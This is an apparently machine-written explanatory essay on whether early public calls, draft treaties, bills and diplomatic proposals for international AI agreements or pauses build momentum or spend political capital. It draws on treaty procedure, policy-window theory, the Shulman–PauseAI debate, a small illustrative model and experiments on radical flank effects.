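# Whether early pushes for international AI treaties build momentum or spend political capital

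## What counts as an early push, and how its effects can be judged

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by international agreement have often come years before governments were ready to adopt them. Some call for a pause, a temporary halt to some or all development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). An open letter in March 2023, for example, called on laboratories to pause for six months. Other proposals call for an indefinite ban on autonomous weapons or on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks).

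An advocate or foreign ministry that wants an international AI treaty can propose one now, when it cannot pass, or wait. Those who propose one now hope that repetition will make the idea familiar, and that they will have a text and allies ready if events turn in their favour. Others prefer to wait because they fear that a premature request will rouse opponents, make its backers look unserious and use up goodwill that a later attempt will need. A ministry that waits can still draft quietly or ask for a smaller measure first. Diplomats faced the same choice over nuclear weapons from 1946 onwards.

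An early push is a public call, draft, bill or diplomatic proposal for an agreement, made when its backers lack the support to get it adopted.

### How an international agreement comes about

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates rights and duties under international law, whatever its title. A declaration may look similar, but according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose that word to show that they are expressing aspirations rather than taking on obligations.

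The treaty process begins when a government or an international body gets the subject onto a forum's agenda. States then agree on a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start bargaining over the text. Negotiators draft and amend the text, and the participating states adopt a final version. At a conference called to negotiate a treaty, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums require consensus instead, so any participating state can block a decision.

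States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It expresses the state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state accepts the treaty's obligations by ratifying it. In many countries the legislature has to approve ratification first, so it can still block a treaty that diplomats have finished negotiating.

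It is hard to predict how long a treaty will take to negotiate. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985) covered some 200 multilateral treaties that the organisation had produced in under 35 years. The Secretary-General could offer only one generalisation about them, which was that the work nearly always goes through several stages, with a small body drafting the text and a body of all the interested states finishing it. Human rights treaties took from a little over a year to a decade or more. Their first drafts might come from a secretariat, a group of experts or a single government, so a draft could be written before anyone asked for it. In the outer space committee, which decides everything by consensus, the time needed was entirely indefinite. The review attributed this partly to the consensus rule, but noted that the rule seemed to speed up national acceptance once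 a text existed.

The Genocide Convention went through quickly. The General Assembly put genocide on its agenda in the autumn of 1946 and passed a resolution that December, and the treaty followed in 1948. By contrast, the Assembly received draft conventions on freedom of information and religious intolerance before it had adopted a declaration on either subject. According to the United Nations account of its human rights work, the Assembly postponed both conventions until it could consider declarations, which are non-binding.

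### Four kinds of push

Anyone can make a public call, such as an open letter, petition or speech, without permission and before any forum has the subject on its agenda. If the call later looks foolish, its backers usually lose little more than some credibility. Its influence may also be narrow. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review of the research (Signé, 2026), cites a study of social media and the US Congress which found that public attention to AI influenced legislators' agendas when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

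A draft treaty commits its backers further. Lawyers, academics or a sympathetic government write the articles of a treaty that no one yet has a mandate to negotiate. They have to decide what it would forbid and who would verify compliance, which gives opponents specific clauses to attack.

Members of a national legislature may use a bill or vote to try to write a pause into domestic law, ratify a treaty that the government has already signed, or instruct the government to negotiate. If they lose, the record shows the vote count and how each member voted.

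In a formal diplomatic proposal, a government asks an international body to take up the subject, grant a negotiating mandate or adopt a text. This is the most direct route to a treaty, but other states can refuse on the record, and the forum may then be useless for years.

One campaign may use all four, but the possible losses differ so much that a foreign ministry can infer very little about the risk of tabling a treaty from how safe it is to sign an open letter.

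### Political capital, the Overton window, backlash and warning shots

Political capital is the goodwill, credibility and favours that let a person or group get others to act. The term implies that every request uses some of it up, and much of the disagreement is about whether goodwill works that way.

The Overton window is the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support without others dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. Overton's colleague Lehman (2009) drew a fairly cautious lesson from it, though admirers of bold demands like to cite it. Lehman argues that politicians mostly react to what the public finds acceptable. A few rare leaders can shift the range themselves, but others who step outside it early risk a hard re-election campaign. A movement can also win too soon.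 Lehman's example is Prohibition, which a social movement achieved but was then too weak to sustain. According to Brown, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, Overton thought it pointless to advocate policies that the public would not accept, and wanted think tanks to work on shifting the debate. These arguments support public calls better than they support bills, because shifting the debate may be a campaigner's job, whereas a senator who votes for something outside the window can lose a seat.

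Backlash is opposition that organises or hardens because of a proposal and would not otherwise have done so. A company that would have lobbied against any limit on its products is an opponent, but its lobbying counts as backlash only if the early push brought it on or made it fiercer.

A warning shot is a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that makes a risk hard to deny. Much of the case for pushing early assumes that one will happen and that whoever has a proposal ready when it does will have the advantage.

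### Kingdon's windows and softening up

The assumption has a respected source in a 1984 study of the US federal government by the American political scientist John Kingdon, which describes policymaking as three separate streams. In the first, problems gain and lose attention. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often with no particular problem in mind. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, they open a window, a limited period in which a previously blocked measure can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone uses them.

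Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention moves quickly while workable policies take years to develop, so it is too late to start on a solution once people are paying attention. Kingdon called the long preparation "softening up". In the passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, it consists of speeches, bills and drafts that advocates put forward, amend in response to the reaction, and put forward again. On this view, a bill that fails may still have served its purpose. The proposals that survive look technically feasible, fit specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, and stand some chance with the public and elected officials. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists, which is another reason to have a proposal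 ready.

In the United States, for example, earlier incidents had already brought many aviation security proposals into debate, so those ideas were available when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made sweeping change possible. A forum post, *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, generalises boldly from such episodes, claiming that most change from outside the Overton window happens when advocates skilfully exploit a crisis.

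Signé reports a finding by Thomas Birkland, one of Kingdon's critics, that disasters do not open policy windows automatically. Much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Other scholars have divided the window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal or a commitment, and a decision window, in which veto powers and party numbers determine the outcome. A warning shot could open an agenda window for an AI treaty without opening the decision window. The review also lists limited organised opposition among the conditions for success. An early push may undermine that condition, because the years spent softening up policymakers also give opponents time to organise.

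Kingdon was writing about Washington, but scholars have since applied his framework in at least 65 countries and to bodies such as the European Union and the UN. Cairney and Zahariadis worry, however, that such a flexible metaphor is hard to test.

### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread among states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides its development into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, committed individuals and groups (norm entrepreneurs) persuade a first set of governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, usually at least about a third of all states, it reaches a tipping point and the cascade begins. Other governments then join because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to keep the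 esteem of their peers, even without domestic pressure. Once a norm is internalised, few people still debate it, as is now the case with women's right to vote.

The norm of women's suffrage took more than eighty years to emerge. The Seneca Falls convention met in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. Some forty-eight did so in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel landmines gained support much faster. About 60 countries supported it in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December.

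Many norms never reach a tipping point. Many of the people who organised the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery also ran a powerful temperance campaign, but it never reached a critical mass. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars cannot say in advance where or when tipping will occur, so an advocate ten years into a campaign cannot use the life cycle model to tell whether it will succeed as suffrage did or stall as temperance did.

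Some states also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's practical aim suffers without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. The landmine norm spread even though the United States stayed out. A treaty on frontier AI probably could not do the same, because without the United States or China it would not cover many of the most important laboratories.

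### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a nuclear proposal of 1946 and to an AI proposal of 2026:

1. What blocked adoption at the time?
2. What grew afterwards, in support, text or institutions?
3. What costs followed, such as organised opposition, discredited backers, a closed forum or a lost vote?
4. What else could explain the outcome?

The obstacle comes first because it limits how much timing could have mattered. If a rival power saw the agreement as a threat to its security, a later or more polite request would probably have failed too, so it would be wrong to blame haste.

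Evidence of growing momentum has to come from outside a campaign's own publicity, such as more governments in favour, clauses reused in a later text, or a committee that continues after the people who asked for it have left. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a subtler sign, which is that governments feel they have to justify departing from a norm. American officials felt compelled to explain why they still needed landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if there were no norm against the weapons.

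The political capital lost in an early push is harder to trace. Meeting minutes record a lost vote, but no document shows that a minister has stopped returning an advocate's calls, so the written record probably understates the loss.

The hardest part of judging a push's effects is ruling out other explanations, because we can't observe what would have happened in 1946 or 2023 without the push. Advocates tend to speak up when a danger is already growing, and that danger would have led some governments to act anyway. Cairney compares policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and by that comparison their success doesn't show that they created the conditions for it. Failures are also hard to attribute to a push, since the opponents who defeated a proposal may have been organising before its backers spoke up.

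The few well-known cases are also unrepresentative, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. The campaigns for a landmine ban and votes for women are famous because they won, and a few others are famous because they failed spectacularly. Draft treaties that drew no notice and did neither good nor harm have mostly been forgotten. Research on lobbying in Washington had a similar problem because scholars often focused on issues that reached the final stages or the newspapers, and most issues do neither.

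Documents can show how an early push had its effect. If negotiators copied clauses from an early draft, or if opponents cited an early proposal when they founded their own organisation, the evidence for a link goes beyond the order of events. Even then, the judgement depends on when it is made. In 1900, after half a century of campaigning for women's suffrage, hardly any country had granted women the vote, and an observer would have had good reason to call the campaign wasted effort.

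## The dispute over whether asking early uses up political capital

Much of the argument about timing goes back to a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of a world with superhuman AI. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why Shulman disliked the idea of imposing pauses on AI research. Shulman had not signed the March 2023 letter, though he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons.

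### Why a late pause might be worth more

Shulman thinks anyone who proposes a pause has to explain what would happen during it. He argues that extra time for safety work becomes more useful as AI grows more powerful and progress speeds up. In his view, the critical period starts when AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI. Technology and industry would then change far faster than now, and the systems might be able to hack the servers they run on or undermine nuclear deterrence. Having six months instead of two to finish a safety task could make an enormous difference at that point. Six months in 2023 would have been less useful because there was less to do with them.

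He also expects the politics to be easier later, because clear evidence of spectacular capabilities would create much more momentum for strong measures.

He also worries that an early pause would make a later one less likely, especially if it were voluntary. If only the companies most worried about extinction stopped, the least worried would gain ground on them. Likewise, if the United States and its allies, which lead in advanced chips, paused alone, they would lose influence to states that carried on. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and data centres, so competitors could have used the time to catch up, leaving the leader less time to spare for safety.

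Shulman would most prefer an international deal that regulates the pace of progress during the critical period. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety, and he ranks a close contest among companies last. He therefore made an exception for a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, which he called "much more suitable". He also liked a US executive order that made developers report the training of powerful new models, because it preserved later options, including a pause.

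That exception matters for treaties because the worry about careless rivals gaining ground mostly disappears if an agreement binds the rivals too. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, reports a message in which Shulman clarified that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad. Others in the same online debate answered that the interview favours a later pause in general. The transcript partly supports them, since Shulman said that willingness to pause would have more impact later, whoever was pausing.

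### The cost of succeeding early and the cost of failing

Shulman's argument contains two claims that people on both sides often conflate. The first is that an early success uses up political capital, because governments or companies that have paused once, with little to show for it, may refuse to pause again when it matters more. The second is that an early request uses up political capital even when it fails.

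Restating the argument, Wiblin suggested that, for any given level of public support, people who worry about AI should ask for measures that add a lot of safety while irritating everyone else as little as possible. A six-month moratorium does badly on that test because it infuriates people who want the benefits of AI quickly and gives those worried about AI little in return. Shulman agreed, and said a pause would be far down the list of things he would ask of policymakers. He would rather use political capital on research into keeping AI systems under control, or on governments' ability to supervise companies and limit corner-cutting. Some measures also help against bioterrorism or AI-assisted coups, so people who have never worried about extinction have reason to support them too.

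Neither man offered a historical case in which one pause had used up the willingness for another. A first pause could easily have the opposite effect, since it might leave behind inspectors, reporting rules and some trust between rivals, all of which would make a second one easier. Both the claim about early success and its opposite are reasonable guesses about human behaviour.

The claim about failed requests has more support, but it covers two different losses. The first is a lost opportunity. An adviser who uses a half-hour meeting with a minister to ask for a pause can't use that time to ask for reporting rules, even if the minister is friendly about the request. The second is backlash, which occurs only if the request angers somebody or gives opponents something to quote. A volunteer who hands out leaflets has no meeting with a minister to waste, but may still provoke backlash that harms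 the adviser.

Some people who are otherwise sympathetic to pause campaigns say that once an advocate is on record as wanting a pause, opponents could cite it in every later negotiation and claim that the advocate's real aim is to destroy America's technological lead. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has separately argued against campaigning for a pause. Moderation, however, offers limited protection from that sort of attack. California's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models and contained no pause, but its backers still faced a fierce campaign before the governor vetoed it in 2024. Some of the hostility that follows a call for a pause would probably have met a milder proposal too, so not all of it is backlash against the call itself.

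One possible compromise is a conditional pause, in which governments or companies agree now to stop later, when tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger. Its supporters expect less opposition because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing and most people accept that a very dangerous system should not be built. It would also address Shulman's concern about pausing too soon. But it is harder to explain to the public, and it works only if the tests are good enough to trigger it in time.

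### What campaigners say in reply

Elmore argues that nobody can time a request so precisely, and called the attempt "too galaxy-brained" (internet slang for too clever by half). Elmore thinks a pause becomes more familiar and popular the longer people have to think about it, and that a warning shot will help the cause mainly if people already know that a pause is supposed to prevent that kind of event. On this view, campaigners build political capital by talking about a pause and cannot save it up by keeping quiet. Elmore also doubts that an early request would lose much support, since most of the people who warn that it will alienate them never supported a pause. Elmore returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on forgotten shifts in opinion.

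This fits Kingdon's account of softening up, but familiarity doesn't always lead to approval. Voters can hear about a proposal for years and like it less each time, particularly if a party they dislike adopts it. Elmore's point about support that never existed applies well to critics who were always hostile, but not to an official who was undecided and now associates the subject with protesters.

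PauseAI, a separate organisation from Elmore's with groups in more than 15 countries, puts more weight on organisation than on persuasion. According to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the capacity to turn a sudden window into political change has to exist before the window opens. They list five conditions for an international pause:

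- a public mandate visible enough to make signing politically rewarding
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a triggering event into action

PauseAI hopes to supply the mandate, the will and the organisation, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy groups. Its history, which began in 2023 with an online chat server, gives some idea of how long that takes. After three years and just under $600,000, its largest protest, in London, had drawn 300 people. Da Rui and Fournes were asking for money when they wrote, so their estimate of the group's importance should be discounted. The slow growth is still decent evidence that a group founded the week after a warning shot would be of little use that month.

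They also describe the problem from a politician's side. At a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament, MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Their essay opens with an imagined legislator who finds a briefing on AI risk convincing but does nothing, because acting would mean spending political capital and confronting an industry that her government is courting. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares this position to that of a fund manager, who keeps clients after a loss only if everyone else lost money too.

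The two campaign groups can both be right, because they are talking about different people's political capital. A movement may gain supporters each time it asks for a pause, while the first minister to repeat the request loses standing with colleagues. Shulman was thinking of people who already have access to policymakers, and their position is closer to the minister's.

Da Rui and Fournes disagree more directly with Shulman about whether the politics will get easier. They expect it to get harder because governments are building AI into public infrastructure and defence, which will make its suppliers more difficult to confront, while parties are committing themselves to claims of an economic windfall and the industry's lobby is growing. Evidence of danger could still strengthen political will, as Shulman expects. Whether the politics gets easier depends on whether alarm grows faster than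 dependence on AI, and neither side can measure that in advance.

They also describe how their own campaign could do harm. The public might come to see it as hostile to technology in general, an impression they think would be slow to reverse. Opponents might present it as a plan for the West to stop while China wins. If a violent faction attached itself to the movement, the damage would be catastrophic unless the group cut ties quickly. Shulman worries about this kind of harm.

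Other defenders of early campaigning concede that a pause has almost no chance in the near future. They argue that governments will not adopt one without a large rise in public concern, which would probably come close to the moment Shulman has in mind. Until then, campaigners are only laying the groundwork. This is a good reply to the claim about early success, because it makes a premature pause very unlikely. The reply could still fail if concern rose for another reason, such as job losses, well before the critical period. It also doesn't answer the objection that failed requests use up political capital, since groundwork consists largely of such requests.

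Treaties also take a long time. Even the Genocide Convention needed about two years, and arms control talks can take years just to begin. If the critical period lasts only months, governments that wait for it to start will not have time to negotiate an agreement from scratch. That seems a strong reason to start drafting and quiet talks early, but a weaker reason to campaign in public, which is most likely to cause backlash.

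### Does winning build influence?

Some advocates answer Shulman with an argument that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made in 2022 when writing about cooperation between AI laboratories. He thought many people mistakenly treated influence as savings, to be built up over years and spent when it mattered most. In his view, people who get things done come to be seen as influential, which makes the next thing easier. As evidence, he cited research on US presidents, which he summed up as "Everybody Loves a Winner". He said scholars had found that success in Congress brings a president more success, higher approval and long-term gains for the party.

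If that is true of AI policy, winning a pause early would raise the chance of winning another. But Hubinger added that a failed attempt has the opposite effect, and recommended starting with small, clear wins and working up to larger ones. His argument counts against Shulman's claim about early success but supports the claim about failed requests, which applies to most early pushes.

The research on presidents is also less settled than Hubinger's summary suggests. A president's victories lead to more victories only if winning makes the president more popular and that popularity produces more wins.

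Some research supports the idea that winning increases popularity. A 2013 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen is about how presidents' approval and their success in Congress cause each other. In *Presidential Leadership in Public Opinion* (2015), Cohen argues that voters care less about what presidents accomplish than about whether they seem to be good leaders, which voters judge by whether a president represents them and is strong. Dealings with Congress affect both impressions, which in turn affect approval ratings and elections.

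The evidence that popularity produces wins is more mixed. After the Gulf War in 1991, 89% of Americans approved of President George H. W. Bush, the highest figure Gallup had recorded. Commentators expected Bush to use that popularity at home, and his aides made an anti-crime bill a centrepiece of his agenda. Democrats came out against the bill within a week of a televised address about it, and the House voted it down.

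Canes-Wrone and de Marchi (2002), in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, note that several studies had found that public approval helped presidents in Congress, while others had found no effect. One of these studies found that a popular president's proposals were more likely to reach the floor of the House or Senate but no more likely to win the vote. A popular campaign for an AI treaty could likewise get the treaty considered without making it more likely to be approved.

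To explain the disagreement, Canes-Wrone and de Marchi examined House votes between 1989 and 2000 on social and regulatory bills that the president had taken a position on. They measured public attention by counting articles about each bill in 36 newspapers. They treated regulatory subjects, such as finance and energy, as complex because voters know less about them than about abortion or gun control and have fewer fixed opinions on them. Public approval helped a president only when a bill was both prominent and complex. On those bills, legislators had reason to fear public attention, and voters were still open to following a popular president.

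A limit on frontier AI would probably meet both conditions while AI is in the news and most voters have no settled view of how to regulate it, which is encouraging for a president who wants one. But the study left out foreign policy, where presidents are thought to have more influence, so it did not test treaties directly. The effect might also fade as campaigners make the issue familiar, because voters who have formed firm opinions are harder to persuade.

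More recently, Cohen and Rottinghaus (2019), in *Constituent Approval and Presidential Support*, assume that a president's approval affects support in Congress and study how party and chamber alter the effect. But Bond and Fleisher, in *The President in the Legislative Arena*, had earlier stressed conditions that presidents do not control, above all which party holds the seats. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi also cite Bond and Fleisher's finding that a president's popularity raised support among members of the president's own party and lowered it among other members. If the same is true of AI, a visible victory for one party's politicians could harden the other party's opposition, making it more difficult to win the two thirds of the US Senate that a treaty needs.

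Even a successful push can use up political capital. In *One Vote Out of Step?*, Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues (2012) found that House Democrats who had voted for President Obama's health care reform, which became law in 2010, did significantly worse in that autumn's elections than Democrats who had voted against it. Among members in similar districts, the estimated penalty was 5.8 percentage points, according to Nyhan's *The effects of health care reform in 2010 and beyond*. Constituents saw the bill's supporters as more liberal, and so as further from their own views. In a simulation, Democrats would have held about 25 more seats if their members in competitive districts had voted no, perhaps enough to keep their majority.

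Nyhan cautions that Republican advertisements might have used other votes to similar effect if the health care vote had not been available. He also did not think the Democrats should have dropped the reform, since parties often accept losses at the polls to enact what they most want. The case still shows that using influence can deplete it. Cohen's two questions help explain why. Passing the bill may have made Democrats look strong, but many voters in marginal districts decided that their representatives no longer represented them.

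Presidents are also an imperfect model for campaigners. A president who loses a vote keeps the office, the veto and the power to make appointments, while a campaign group has little beyond its reputation and its members. This could make early failures more dangerous for campaigners, or nearly harmless if hardly anyone notices. On balance, the research modestly supports Hubinger's advice about small wins, but it offers very little support to anyone who cites him in favour of a large request that is sure to fail.

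### The objection to hiding one's real position

The case for waiting can lead people to keep quiet about what they believe. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, attacked that habit in a 2023 post. They kept meeting people who privately thought it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. These people considered a stop infeasible and promoted milder policies instead, and they avoided stating their real view for fear of looking extreme. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false.

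Leahy and Alfour also think that keeping quiet is bad strategy. If experts who want a stop don't say so when politicians ask, the position looks rarer than it is, and the few who state it openly suffer more for it. Leahy and Alfour say that people have told them many times that they are a minority voice. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complain that AI safety researchers endorsed such policies loudly while keeping quiet about wanting a stop, and that opponents used the endorsements to make a moratorium look extreme. They accept that speaking openly brings some personal harm in the short term, but they expect the harm to shrink as more people speak, since those who feel confined by the Overton window help keep it in place.

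Readers of the post raised two good objections. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they do not misstate their preference elsewhere. Another asked whether most people at the organisations concerned believed that progress should stop. If they did not, the accusation would treat an ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from their own conversations, which are a poor guide to how many people privately held that view.

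The objection is strongest against people who conceal a belief, and it does not apply to Shulman, who explained in public why he had not signed the 2023 letter. It also does not settle what to ask for, since an adviser can tell a minister that a pause would be best and then request a reporting rule. Opponents may repeat only the remark about a pause, so candour carries some of the same risks as an early push, though probably smaller ones.

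### A simple model of the choice

A small model can show which of these disagreements matter most. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose that a group can push for an agreement now or wait for a window, and let:

- *p* be the chance that the agreement passes now
- *q* be the chance that a window opens later
- *s* be the chance that it passes in that window if nobody has pushed early
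- *m* be the amount that preparation from an early push adds to *s*
- *b* be the amount that backlash takes away from *s*
- *v_e* and *v_l* be the values of an early and a late success

A group that waits can expect a value of *q·s·v_l*. A group that pushes early succeeds at once with probability *p* and gets *v_e*. Otherwise it has to hope for a window, in which its chance of success is now *s + m − b*. Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of pushing gives the gain from pushing early:

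*p(v_e − q·s·v_l) + (1 − p)·q·(m − b)·v_l*

The first part covers a push that succeeds immediately, so the group gets that result instead of whatever it could have expected by waiting. The second part covers a failed push, which matters only because it affects a later window.

Suppose *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.3, *v_e* = 0.3 and *v_l* = 1. An immediate success is unlikely and, as Shulman would expect, worth much less than a late one. The first part is 0.02 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.003, and the second is 0.49 × (*m* − *b*).

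| Gain from preparation (*m*) | Loss from backlash (*b*) | Chance of passing in a window after a failed push | Gain from pushing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | +0.0275 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.0215 |

Waiting is worth 0.15 in every row. Pushing early does better unless backlash exceeds preparation by more than about 0.006 (0.6 percentage points). So whether pushing early is better than waiting depends almost entirely on whether *m* is larger than *b*.

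The value of an early success hardly affects the decision here, because early success is so unlikely. If an early pause were worth nothing, preparation would have to exceed backlash by about 0.006 for the push to be worthwhile. If it were worth as much as a late pause, the push would be worthwhile unless backlash exceeded preparation by about 0.035. So Shulman's claim about early success could well be correct and still make little difference. The value of early success would matter much more if *p* were 0.3, but a proposal with that much support would be a borderline case of an early push.

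An early success may be worth taking even if a late one would be worth more. With these numbers, a late success is only 15% likely, so an early pause is worth 0.3, more than the expected value of waiting, which is 0.15. Someone confident that a window will open and that the agreement will pass in it should be more reluctant to accept an early pause.

The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats an early success as final, but one pause might make another easier, as Hubinger's argument implies, or harder, as Shulman fears. It also holds *q* fixed, though campaigning might help to open a window. A late success may not come in time to prevent the harm, which would lower *v_l*. The values of *m* and *b* will differ between an open letter and a formal diplomatic proposal, and may change with repetition if later appeals teach people nothing new but still annoy them.

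The comparison with doing nothing also overstates the value of an early push. A group that delays asking for a pause can ask for reporting rules in the meantime and may get them, but the formula omits that benefit. *b* excludes harm to other measures, such as a transparency bill that fails because legislators associate it with a ban. Finally, the group in the model acts alone, whereas in practice a cautious organisation can stay silent and still suffer the backlash from a bolder one's demands, or benefit from looking reasonable beside it.

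## What experiments show about radical demands

Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a radical organisation changes how people see a more moderate one on the same side. The effect is positive if the moderate organisation gains support as a result, and negative if it loses support.

The American sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying the US civil rights movement. Many people believed that militant black activists had provoked a white backlash and that moderate organisations had suffered for it. Haines tested this by looking at the moderates' income. His study covered donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements. The outside donors included churches, trade unions, foundations, companies and the government (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement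 Flank Actions*). The moderates' income rose as the radical groups grew more prominent.

The radicals may not have caused the rise, since donors could have been responding to the same events that produced the radicals. Cause and effect could even run the other way, if radicals turn to disruption because moderates are getting all the attention.

Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines a group's radicalism by how far outsiders see its aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate, so radicalism depends on the audience. A call for an AI pause may sound extreme to a trade minister but reasonable to most voters.

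### Radical methods and radical goals

Protest groups with extreme goals often also use extreme methods, so it is hard to tell from history which of the two affects support for moderate groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the effects of goals and methods in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied one group's goal and methods, and described the other, a moderate group, identically to everyone.

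The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about an animal rights group. The group's radical goal was to end all human consumption of animals, and its moderate goal was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical goal was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years.

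The moderate group gained a little support when the other group used radical methods. Its average support was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the other group did not use them. In the climate experiment the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both gaps are about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or go to its events. Simpson and his co-authors attribute this to contrast, saying that a group that lobbies looks less radical beside one that throws stones, so participants identify with the moderate group more.

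Radical goals made almost no difference to support for the moderates:

| Other group's methods | Other group's goal | Support for the moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for the moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

An early push for an AI treaty usually pairs a radical goal with ordinary methods such as letters, speeches and diplomatic notes. Support for the moderates was slightly higher with that combination than when both goal and methods were moderate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged across moderate and radical methods, a radical goal changed support in the climate experiment by about half a point. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of nearly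 three points either way, so the experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit or a small harm.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical goal hurt the group that held it. Average support for the group was 4.46 when its goal was moderate and 2.53 when it wanted to abolish meat. If pause campaigns work the same way, the campaigners lose goodwill and the moderates gain nothing measurable. The loss may well be smaller for AI, though, because most people would have to change what they eat if the animal rights group won, while few would notice a pause in training new models.

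Simpson and colleagues concede that their design favours a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. They also heard no opponent claim that the groups were really the same, though in politics opponents are usually quick to do so.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known test of the effect on a real campaign took place in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (*Nature Sustainability*, 2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The researchers linked this rise, which took two weeks, to people's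 growing awareness of Just Stop Oil.

A rise of 3.3 percentage points is worthwhile, but the study had no comparison group of Britons who had missed the protests. The annual UN climate conference opened in Egypt that same week and could have improved the standing of any respectable environmental group. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who follow climate news would have heard about both the conference and the protests. Ostarek is also research director of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances climate activism.

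The case is also close to the reverse of a treaty call, which makes a radical demand by conventional methods. Just Stop Oil blocked traffic to pursue a fairly limited demand, an end to new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. The case therefore supports the finding that radical methods can help moderates, but offers very little evidence about radical demands.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar pair of groups in Germany for longer. The researchers used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to Fridays for Future, the moderate group. After a month of heavy coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads and vandalised property, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have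 expected. Readers' comments were also more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones. The gains did not last, and over longer periods the only clear effect was negative, among readers of the left-leaning outlets.

### Experiments in which radicals do harm

Two of the researchers behind the animal rights and climate experiments, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, had already studied how extreme protest affects the cause itself. With Chloe Kovacheff, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after reading about extreme protests on its behalf. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic,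 along with blocking traffic and damaging property, so a campaign for an AI treaty could qualify as extreme through its rhetoric alone.

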